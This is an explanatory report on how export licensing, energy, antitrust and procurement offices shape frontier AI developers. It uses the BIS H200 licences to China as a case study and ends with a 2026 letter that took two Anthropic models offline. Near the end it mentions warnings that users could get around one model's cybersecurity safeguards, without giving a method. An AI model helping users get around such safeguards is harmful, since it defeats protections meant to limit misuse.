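# How ordinary government offices affect frontier AI: licensing, permits, standards, procurement and antitrust

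## What frontier AI needs from government offices, and how to measure an office's leverage

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. A few recent laws deal with such companies directly, but much of what governments do to them comes through far older offices: export licensing desks, electricity regulators, air-permit offices, antitrust staff, state attorneys general, standards committees and purchasing departments. Officials there apply general rules about trade, power, pollution, competition, charities and public spending, and rarely decide anything about AI as such. But a developer that cannot get a licence, a grid connection or a contract has to build, release or sell something different, or do it later.

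### From chips to customers

Frontier models run on specialised processors, and many of the best come from one US designer, Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which of these processors may leave the country. Its control list covered more than 3,000 items in 2024, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law and AI. An export licence is permission to send a controlled item abroad or to release it to a foreign person, because showing a controlled item to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States.

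The chips need electricity, and a large data centre can draw as much as a city. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, and state commissions regulate the local utilities. A zoning board decides whether the data centre can be built on a given site, and a state or local air-quality office issues permits for its turbines or diesel generators.

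Government offices also affect how a developer raises money and what legal form it takes. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so they have a say when a developer that began as a nonprofit wants to restructure. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review a company's filings before it sells shares to the public. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, screens foreign investors. If the developer wants to buy a rival or form a large partnership, antitrust staff at the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may examine the deal.

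A company selling a finished model deals with two more kinds of office. In Europe, standards committees write harmonised standards, which are technical documents requested by the European Commission that give companies a recognised way to meet an EU law. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates shared contracts for federal agencies, and each agency's security officials must accept the risk of running a system before staff can use it.

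### Who decides

Career officials do most of the daily work in these offices and expect to stay when the government changes. Political appointees supervise them. The elected leadership chooses these appointees, and they normally leave with it. FERC, the FTC and the SEC are independent commissions, each run by several members who vote on decisions. The president picks the members with the Senate's consent, but Congress gave them fixed terms to keep them at some distance from the president.

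All of these people have discretion, meaning they can choose between lawful decisions. A rule may require a licensing officer to refuse exports that threaten national security, but the officer still has to judge whether a particular sale to a particular buyer does so.

Michael Lipsky's *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) is the classic account of such discretion, drawn from police stations, classrooms and courts. It defines street-level bureaucrats as officials who constantly deal with citizens, have considerable independence on the job, and can have large effects on the people concerned. These officials have too little time and information, work under threat or challenge, and face conflicting expectations, so they invent shortcuts. A lower-court judge with tens of thousands of cases a year cannot study each defendant, so the judge handles bail and sentencing by routine,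 with the aim of clearing the docket, and that routine becomes the policy in practice.

Lipsky thought the theory applied best to poor and minority clients, who have few resources and depend heavily on the office. Nvidia and OpenAI have lawyers, but like Lipsky's defendants and pupils, they cannot go to a different office. Lipsky also argued that administrators act freely inside a "zone of indifference", but when the public divides over an issue, outsiders start to scrutinise practices they used to ignore, and discretion shrinks. By that reasoning, an export officer had more freedom over AI chips when few politicians knew what the chips were for.

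James Q. Wilson, in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, traced bad service mostly to causes outside the office. He compared a Massachusetts motor-vehicle registry with a nearby McDonald's. The restaurant had far more rules and paid its workers less, yet its queues moved faster. The registry's managers could not keep money they saved, hire or buy as they judged best, or choose their own goals. In 1981 the agency lost 400 workers, about a quarter of its staff, while its workload rose. A manager who shortened the queue would attract motorists from the Boston office, and the queue would grow back. Any permit office whose budget stays flat while applications multiply faces the same incentives.

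Wilson also divided an agency's staff into executives, managers and operators, who do the front-line work. *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) explains that programmes can fail when these roles are poorly coordinated and nobody handles the problems that fall between them. For example, a licensing officer may finish a careful review and a division head may keep the backlog in order while an appointee waits for a signal from the White House. The applicant then has no answer, even though all three are doing their jobs.

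Agencies differ in how much freedom they win from politicians. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) traced this through the US Post Office and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928. Carpenter argued that officials gained autonomy when they built a reputation for competence and ties to many outside groups, which made it politically risky to overrule them. On this account, an office with few technical experts and no allies outside government has little protection from being overruled, whatever powers its statute grants.

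### How politicians control agencies in advance

When officials have room to choose, elected politicians often can't effectively punish the choices they dislike. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) shows why by treating every possible policy as a point on a map. The House, the Senate and the president each have a favourite point and prefer policies closer to it. These three points form a triangle. If a law settles on point B inside the triangle and the agency that carries it out delivers point Q, also inside, moving from Q back to B would leave at least one of the three worse off. Any one of them can block a new law (the model leaves out veto overrides), so the agency's choice stands.

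If the agency moves outside the triangle, all three can agree to correct it. But they would bargain from a new starting point, so the deal they reach will probably not be B. The president can get around this problem by dismissing the heads of executive agencies and issuing orders without Congress.

Congress therefore tries to steer agencies in advance through procedure. It can require an agency to announce a proposed rule, take comments, hold hearings and build a written record. It can also decide who bears the burden of proof. A drug company has to prove its product safe before selling it, whereas for chemicals the regulator had to prove danger. Such choices tilt later decisions towards the groups the law's backers wanted to favour, which scholars call "stacking the deck". Procedure also slows the agency down, and McCubbins and colleagues treat much of that delay as intended. A slow, public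 process lets affected companies alert politicians, or raise a "fire alarm", while the politicians can still step in.

The evidence for this theory is weaker than its logic. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested the deck-stacking claim by studying the notice-and-comment process in a Medicare payment reform. The agency responded more to physicians who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. *Agency Design and Political Control* reports that virtually no empirical work links an agency's design to its political responsiveness. Design seldom varies within one agency, and the outputs of different agencies are hard to compare. A statute that makes a commission independent is therefore, by itself, poor evidence of how its members will behave.

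### Five forms of administrative power

An office can affect a developer by refusing, by delaying, by attaching conditions, by defining terms or by demanding information.

Refusal is the easiest form of leverage to see. Between 2012 and 2024, presidents blocked six acquisitions on the recommendation of CFIUS, and three of the target companies made semiconductors or the equipment to make them. Delay is harder to see because an application can wait in an export licence queue without any official signing a refusal, and the applicant may then have nothing to challenge in court.

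An office can attach conditions when it approves something or settles a dispute. In several data cases, the FTC settled only if the company agreed to delete models it had developed from illegally collected data.

The definitions an office writes can affect a whole market. In October 2022 BIS set technical limits for chips that needed a licence for China, and Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 processors to fall below them and sold the new versions as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS changed the rule to cover those too. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

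The main test of an office's power to demand information from AI developers came under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, when the Commerce Department required developers of powerful models to report on their training, security and safety test results.

Officials can combine these powers. BIS can send a single company an is-informed letter, which imposes a new licence requirement on a named item with immediate effect. Nvidia received one on August 26, 2022, covering exports of certain chips to China and Russia. With that letter, BIS both defined a new category of controlled chip and gave itself the power to refuse each sale. BIS did not have to give public notice or hold a comment period, so politicians and customers did not get the slow warning that McCubbins and colleagues describe. They learned of the decision after it was in force.

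### The 2024 ranking of existing powers

In a 2024 memo, written when a federal licensing law for AI looked distant, LawAI examined which existing legal powers officials could use to track or license frontier AI hardware, the creation of models, and their spread. It concluded that these powers could not add up to a full licensing system. It then ranked eleven groups of powers by how useful and realistic they seemed.

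| Order | Legal power | Use that LawAI expected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense Production Act | Already tracking model development; further use reasonably likely |
| 2 | Export controls | Already licensing chips; new uses likely soon |
| 3 | Emergency powers | Sanctions law already in use for checks on cloud customers; communications law unlikely |
| 4 | Conditions on federal funding | Reasonably likely in some form |
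| 5 | FTC consumer protection | Unlikely for licensing, somewhat likely for tracking |
| 6 | CFIUS review | Unlikely as a direct tool, helpful as support |
| 7 | Atomic Energy Act | Somewhat unlikely without a new law |
| 8 | Copyright | Unlikely directly, with probable side effects |
| 9 | Antitrust | Unlikely directly; restraint could permit safety agreements between developers |
| 10 | Biological and chemical weapons laws | Unlikely |
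| 11 | Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens | Unlikely |

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, came first because the Commerce Department was already relying on its information-gathering section for the reports under Executive Order 14110. This was unusual, because Commerce had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of defence-related industries and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Another part of the Act lets the president put government contracts ahead of private ones, which in theory could steer scarce chips away from a developer. LawAI doubted that any president would do this, since even in the pandemic officials had used the power to speed up production of masks and ventilators, never to hold an industry back.

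Export controls generally do not cover software that its maker has published openly, and in the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption code as unconstitutional restraints on speech. LawAI thought the case for controlling model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might be stronger because people cannot read them as communication. A company could avoid funding conditions simply by refusing federal money.

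Some of this is now out of date, because the reporting duty lost its basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The ranking also omits electricity regulators, air-permit offices, state attorneys general and standards committees. LawAI was looking for ways to license AI, whereas those offices deal with power lines, exhaust fumes, charitable assets and technical vocabulary. Their decisions can still bind a developer. A ranking by likelihood of use doesn't measure how much a power affects developers, because an office may use one every week and change very little.

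### Five questions for judging leverage

Leverage here means how much an office's decision changes what a frontier developer does, compared with what the developer would have done without it. Five questions give a rough measure.

1. Does the decision bind the developer or its supplier?
2. Can the developer avoid it?
3. How long does it delay?
4. Who can overrule it?
5. Did an outcome change?

A decision that binds only a supplier can matter as much as one addressed to the developer. The August 2022 letter went to Nvidia, but Chinese AI companies had to look for other chips. Avoiding a decision is costly, since it may mean redesigning a product, moving a site or giving up a customer. Other agencies, as well as higher authorities, can help overturn an office's decision. When the FTC won an injunction against the chip company Qualcomm for anticompetitive conduct, the Justice Department took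 Qualcomm's side on appeal and attached a Defense Department official's statement that the injunction would harm national security. The appeals court put the injunction on hold, citing those concerns, and later overturned it.

The last question is the hardest to answer because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a developer had already decided to abandon a site, for example, the refusal of its air permit did not affect the outcome.

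The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 shows how the answers can differ. It bound developers directly, and a company training a large enough model had no obvious way to avoid it. But it did not delay training, because a developer could file its report and continue. A single person had the power to cancel the duty and did so. The government learned more about frontier models, but the duty did not require any company to change a model or withhold one. This use of the power at the top of LawAI's list therefore had low leverage.

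### What a delay costs in AI time

A three-month delay matters less to a bridge than to frontier AI, which changes quickly. One way to measure that speed is the time horizon, used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent is expected to complete at a given success rate, often 50%. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly gaining the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The working assumption here is that time horizons double every 110 days, or about 3.6 months.

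If a review lasts *D* days and horizons double every *T* days, the horizon of the best models grows by a factor of 2 to the power *D*/*T* during the review. With a doubling time of 110 days, a 90-day review spans about 0.8 doublings, so the horizon grows about 1.8 times. A 210-day review spans about 1.9 doublings, so the horizon grows about 3.8 times. If the best models could handle ten-hour tasks on the day an application arrived, they would handle tasks of about 38 hours by the end of the longer review, and officials would be ruling on a system well behind the best models.

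The answer depends on the assumed doubling time, though METR's estimates of it look fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the assumed 110 days were off by 10%, the 210-day review would span 1.7 to 2.1 doublings. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

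Benchmark trends may not be the right way to measure how much a delay matters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the trend predicted. If Naam is right, a seven-month wait sets a developer back less in useful capability than 1.9 doublings would suggest.

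The calculation also describes the whole field, while a review usually delays only one thing. A developer waiting for a grid connection, for example, can keep training in its existing data centres. The calculation measures pace, not harm or benefit, so a 210-day review that stops a dangerous export gets the same result, 1.9, as a 210-day wait caused by a lost form.

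## Export licences for AI chips

To sell 75,000 H200 processors to a Chinese internet company, Nvidia would need an export licence, even though the H200 dates from 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's main chips. Nvidia would apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau's *Part 750*, the part of the US export rules that covers licence applications, sets a deadline for each later step.

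### Ninety days on paper

The review period starts when BIS registers the application by entering it into its electronic system. Within nine days, a licensing officer checks that the papers are complete and that Nvidia has classified the chip correctly. The officer can then approve the sale, announce an intention to refuse it, return the application, or refer it to other departments. A sensitive sale to China goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial has to cite the legal basis. If a department doesn't answer in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

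When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, considers their recommendations and decides. A department that loses can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, but only an official in a post that requires Senate confirmation can make the request. From this stage on, political appointees direct the case. The Advisory Committee decides by majority vote. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Commerce Secretary chairs and which also decides by majority vote. The last appeal goes to the president.

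| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's initial review | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the Operating Committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

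If every stage takes the full time allowed, the process lasts exactly 90 days. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president by then.

The departments don't always work from the same information. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified site that few Defense and Energy staff could open. Some reviewers had recommended denial just to start a dispute, because BIS shares more information once a dispute begins. Defense officials also named seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed to. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and said the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the sale.

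### Where applications wait

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can pause the deadline for reviewing a licence application in some cases, such as while the applicant answers questions, US officials check that a buyer is reliable, or a foreign government gives assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. Checks on buyers can't explain many of the delays, because BIS completed only 54 of them before licensing in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and it processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025.

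An application can also stall before the clock starts or while it is running. BIS has to register a complete application "promptly", but no rule sets a number of days. If BIS returns a faulty application, the company starts again from day zero. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) describes applications that stalled partway through the process in early 2025. An industry association had heard that the acting head of BIS had asked to review licences for "policy alignment" and that licensing officers had put some of them in a "hold" status.

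A year later, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, surveyed exporters for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Several said that applications to export to China seemed to stop at final approval until BIS's leaders gave policy guidance. Others described long waits before BIS assigned an officer.

BIS has to explain a refusal in writing, give the company 20 days to respond, and allow an appeal. But it can hold an application without explaining why, and the application isn't automatically approved after 90 days.

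Outsiders can't tell how many licence applications are pending. BIS's annual report gives only one average processing time for the whole year. According to CongressDocket, a House bill, H.R. 8289, would require quarterly figures on how many applications are on hold, referred to another agency, signed off by the licensing officer or countersigned, along with median and average processing times.

### Why the figures differ

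Published waiting times range from about five weeks to more than a year.

| Source | Period | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Fiscal 2023 | Applications BIS processed | Average 38 days |
| BIS | 2024 | Applications BIS processed | Average 60 days |
| BIS | 2025 | Applications BIS processed | Average 62 days |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | First half of 2025 | Members' chip exports to allies | Average 76 days |
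| CSIS | January to March 2026 | Each company's own average | 56% above 180 days |

The 76-day figure covers more than AI chips, although news reports have applied it to them specifically. The trade association collected it from members such as Intel and AMD, and it includes both older and cutting-edge chips going to countries like Canada, Japan and the UK. It appears in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026. Someone familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chips for allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the figure comes from an unusual group of sales.

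BIS's average processing times cover every kind of product it licenses, including firearms and oil equipment, so quick routine cases pull them down. They also leave out applications that BIS hasn't finished, so a growing backlog can make the office look faster than it is. If an office closes 95 applications in 40 days each and leaves five on hold, its average is 40 days. If it finally closes those five after 400 days each, the average for all 100 rises to 58 days.

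CSIS surveyed companies online through three trade associations for the chip and technology industries. It requested one response per company, from the head of trade compliance or someone in a similar role. Of the 41 people who started the survey, 31 gave substantive answers. About two-thirds worked for semiconductor companies, and 94% worked for companies with more than 500 employees. Among those who reported licence review times, 56% had averages above 180 days, 33% had averages of at least 300 days, and only 22% had averages within the legal limit. These percentages are consistent with 15, 9 and 6 companies out of 27.

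Companies with bad experiences had more reason to answer the survey, and the associations' members have a direct interest in licensing policy. CSIS acknowledges both problems and couldn't verify the answers. Each company also counts once, however many applications it filed. The survey is good evidence that some large chip companies typically wait more than six months, but it doesn't show what share of all applications takes that long.

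The same caution applies to the figures for China. Companies that listed China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, against 135 for the rest, but the two groups had only 20 and seven companies. CSIS also didn't ask for separate waiting times by destination, so the 210 days include these companies' sales to other countries.

A second industry survey asked about pending applications, which BIS's average leaves out. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports 31 responses to the July survey by the US-China Business Council, a business group. Two-thirds of the companies had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years.

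Most of the rise in average processing time, from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 62 days in 2025, came before the Trump administration took office, though critics often cite those two figures to blame the administration. The average had already reached 60 days in 2024, and the 2025 figure includes the effect of a 43-day government shutdown. The best evidence that licensing got worse after January 2025 is companies' accounts of holds and long-pending files, which the average can't confirm or rule out.

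### Fewer officers and a closer grip at the top

Licensing staff were stretched well before 2025. GAO found that BIS had 217 posts in its licensing and rule-writing unit in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, while applications processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. Applications per post rose from about 114 to 174. BIS had last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016.

Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the unit's 218 employees had left by April 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement staff.

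The smaller staff probably doesn't explain the long waits by itself. Applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, according to the person familiar with BIS. If staff fell by 19%, as they did across BIS as a whole, each remaining employee had only about 5% more applications to handle. Lost experience may matter more, since nine of the senior officials who left had worked at BIS for at least a decade.

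Political control over individual licences also tightened. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS, has insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, and his predecessors rarely weighed in on individual ones. When companies complain about delays, he reportedly tells them to call him. Some of Bloomberg's sources also said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanded the final word and held up chip licences. The person familiar with BIS said the account of Lutnick's involvement was false and denied that closer control had caused a backlog.

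### Is delay a safeguard?

The administration says it is slower because it reviews licence applications more carefully. A White House spokesman told Bloomberg that the days of "rubberstamping" were over. BIS points to its Entity List of foreign companies whose purchases of US goods need a licence because of security concerns. It says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to listed companies, mostly Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, compared with 16 granted in the last three quarters of 2025. These figures may justify more refusals, but they don't justify slower decisions, because BIS can refuse an application well within 90 days.

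Waiting itself has some security value. A Chinese AI developer can't train on chips that are still awaiting a licence, and at the doubling time assumed earlier, AI time horizons grow almost fourfold in 210 days. But delays also hurt exporters. In the CSIS survey, 54% of companies had lost business or contracts because of them. Among the US-China Business Council's respondents, 82% had pending licences for items that foreign suppliers could match, and 73% had lost sales to Chinese competitors. When a Chinese supplier fills the order, the American company loses a customer and the delay has no security benefit. That argument is weaker for the best AI chips, if buyers can't get equally good ones elsewhere.

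Frontier developers can also face licensing delays without exporting any hardware. In Zheng's survey, 35% of companies reported delays in getting licences to share controlled technology or source code with foreign employees, and companies described difficulty recruiting people and staffing research projects.

### The H200 and China

Nvidia's H200 chip is the best-documented case of a president seeking approval for a particular kind of export licence. Before December 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell the chip to China with a presumption of denial, meaning that applicants could expect a refusal. On December 8, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for this, and the company agreed to give the US government 25% of its revenue from H200 sales in China (Stanciuc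 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

BIS put the decision into a rule on January 13, 2026. It announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would now judge applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. An applicant has to show that:

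- the exports won't reduce the production capacity available to US customers;
- the Chinese buyer has export compliance procedures and screens its own customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

On February 24, David Peters, a Commerce Department official, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* later blamed processing delays at BIS. But the rule was only 42 days old when Peters testified, less than half the time BIS has to process an ordinary application.

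Licence files are normally confidential, but on November 19 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish records on AI chip exports to China from December 2025 to May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. BIS had approved 879,868 of these, or 26%, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The records don't show how many of the rest BIS had refused and how many were still awaiting a decision.

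The tables are dated May 11 and mark the approved sales "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia had permission to sell 75,000 chips to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD could sell 75,000 to each of four buyers: a ByteDance subsidiary, a Tencent subsidiary, DiDi and Kuaishou.

About 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, were for four groups on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30% of the chips sent to China. However, the records show only approvals, not deliveries, and the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their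 licences.

### What stopped the chips

By May 11 at the latest, the queue was no longer delaying the chips that BIS approved. The January conditions don't explain their absence either, since BIS approved these applications under them. The conditions may have limited how many chips BIS approved, as Nvidia describes its licences as carrying "strict conditions and limited volumes".

In May Reuters reported that about ten companies had clearance but none had received any chips. In July Kessler told Mast's committee that there had been "very few" shipments. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August some chips were reaching the mainland, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Several large internet companies eventually got about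 10,000 H200s each, or about 13% of the allowance for a buyer licensed for 75,000.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS had already approved any chips that arrived there legally. The reported stock is slightly larger than the May records allow, since at least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's, which leaves no more than 580,000 for Nvidia. Either BIS approved more H200s after May or the estimate is a little high.

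In mid-November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped selling licensed H200-family chips to China.

US review held the chips back during the winter, then Beijing did from about May, and finally Nvidia's own decision did. BIS had a great deal of leverage over Chinese developers while it was expected to refuse licences. Once it began approving sales, its decisions mattered much less because Beijing was blocking most deliveries.

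The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November that Kessler had nevertheless pressed BIS staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them described cases in which he told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc. The rules allow BIS to overrule a department, but only through the Operating Committee and with a chance to appeal. It isn't publicly known whether these cases followed this process. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked BIS in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) whether its dispute committees were still meeting regularly.

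At least one approval suggests that the licence review missed warning signs it is meant to catch. BIS cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers even though the company had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). The Commerce Department defends its approach by citing the extra security requirements in the January rule.

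If these accounts are right, Kessler slowed down routine licences by reviewing them himself and sped up the ones the president had promised. The time an application took then depended more on the administration's plans for the sale than on the career officer handling it.

### A rule from outside the office

Much of BIS's rule-writing stalled too. The bureau added 142 names to the Entity List in 2025, but none between October 9, 2025 and late July 2026, according to Warren's letter. In 2023 it added 465. The letter cites reports that BIS declined to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies. Days after the rule came out, China moved to limit US access to rare earth magnets, and the administration suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

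The broadest plan for AI chips remained unresolved for longer. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of some AI models' weights. In May 2025, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it. For the next 18 months, companies weren't sure which parts still applied.

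Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and smugglers were suspected of diverting chips to China. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, drawing on six high-level sources, that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on November 5, 2026, but that Lutnick and Kessler resisted. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned of a trade war with China and, after losing the argument, offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that the Treasury Secretary had confronted Lutnick and didn't immediately comment on the other claims.

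Ten days after that meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS supplied the legal authority, and political leaders elsewhere in the government decided what the rule would say.

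The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-based companies. It formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, so frontier developers no longer face that licence requirement for their own models.

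Data centres that already serve such Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has 90 days to decide an ordinary application, but most of the companies in the CSIS survey reported averages of twice that. Unless BIS prioritises these applications, a data centre could apply on the first day and still miss the deadline because BIS had not yet made a decision.

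## The export-control letter that took two AI models offline

A licence application can wait months at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the same export rules let the Commerce Department act within hours. On Friday, June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter about its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That night the company switched both off for every customer worldwide. This was the first time the US government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

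### How an is-informed letter works

Normally a company finds out whether it needs a licence by looking up its product on the public control list, which BIS changes by publishing a rule. If BIS decides that one company's exports of a particular item carry too much risk, it can also require a licence without changing the list, by sending that company an is-informed letter like the one Nvidia received in 2022. The requirement applies immediately and without public notice, but only to that company, so competitors can keep exporting similar products.

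An ordinary licence decision begins with the company's application, and other departments can object. The government can issue an is-informed letter without an application or other departments' agreement. The company can then apply for a licence in the ordinary way. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't apply for a licence for each one, so for the public version the requirement amounted to a ban.

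Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

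The letter also applied to foreigners inside the United States, through the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, letting an Indian engineer read controlled source code in San Francisco counts as an export to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. Anthropic employees who were foreign persons also lost access, and Rozenshtein warned that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

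### From a voluntary scheme to a ban

Ten days before the letter, on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked agencies to set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models before release. The government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the government consults. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Pillsbury noted.

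Agencies had until August 1 to design this scheme, according to Latham & Watkins. Anthropic had no finished process to follow when it launched its models on June 9, but it had worked with the US government in the weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic had blocked Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5, from cybersecurity tasks. It opened Fable to all users and limited Mythos to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that look for and fix weaknesses in software.

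On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The Decoder reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

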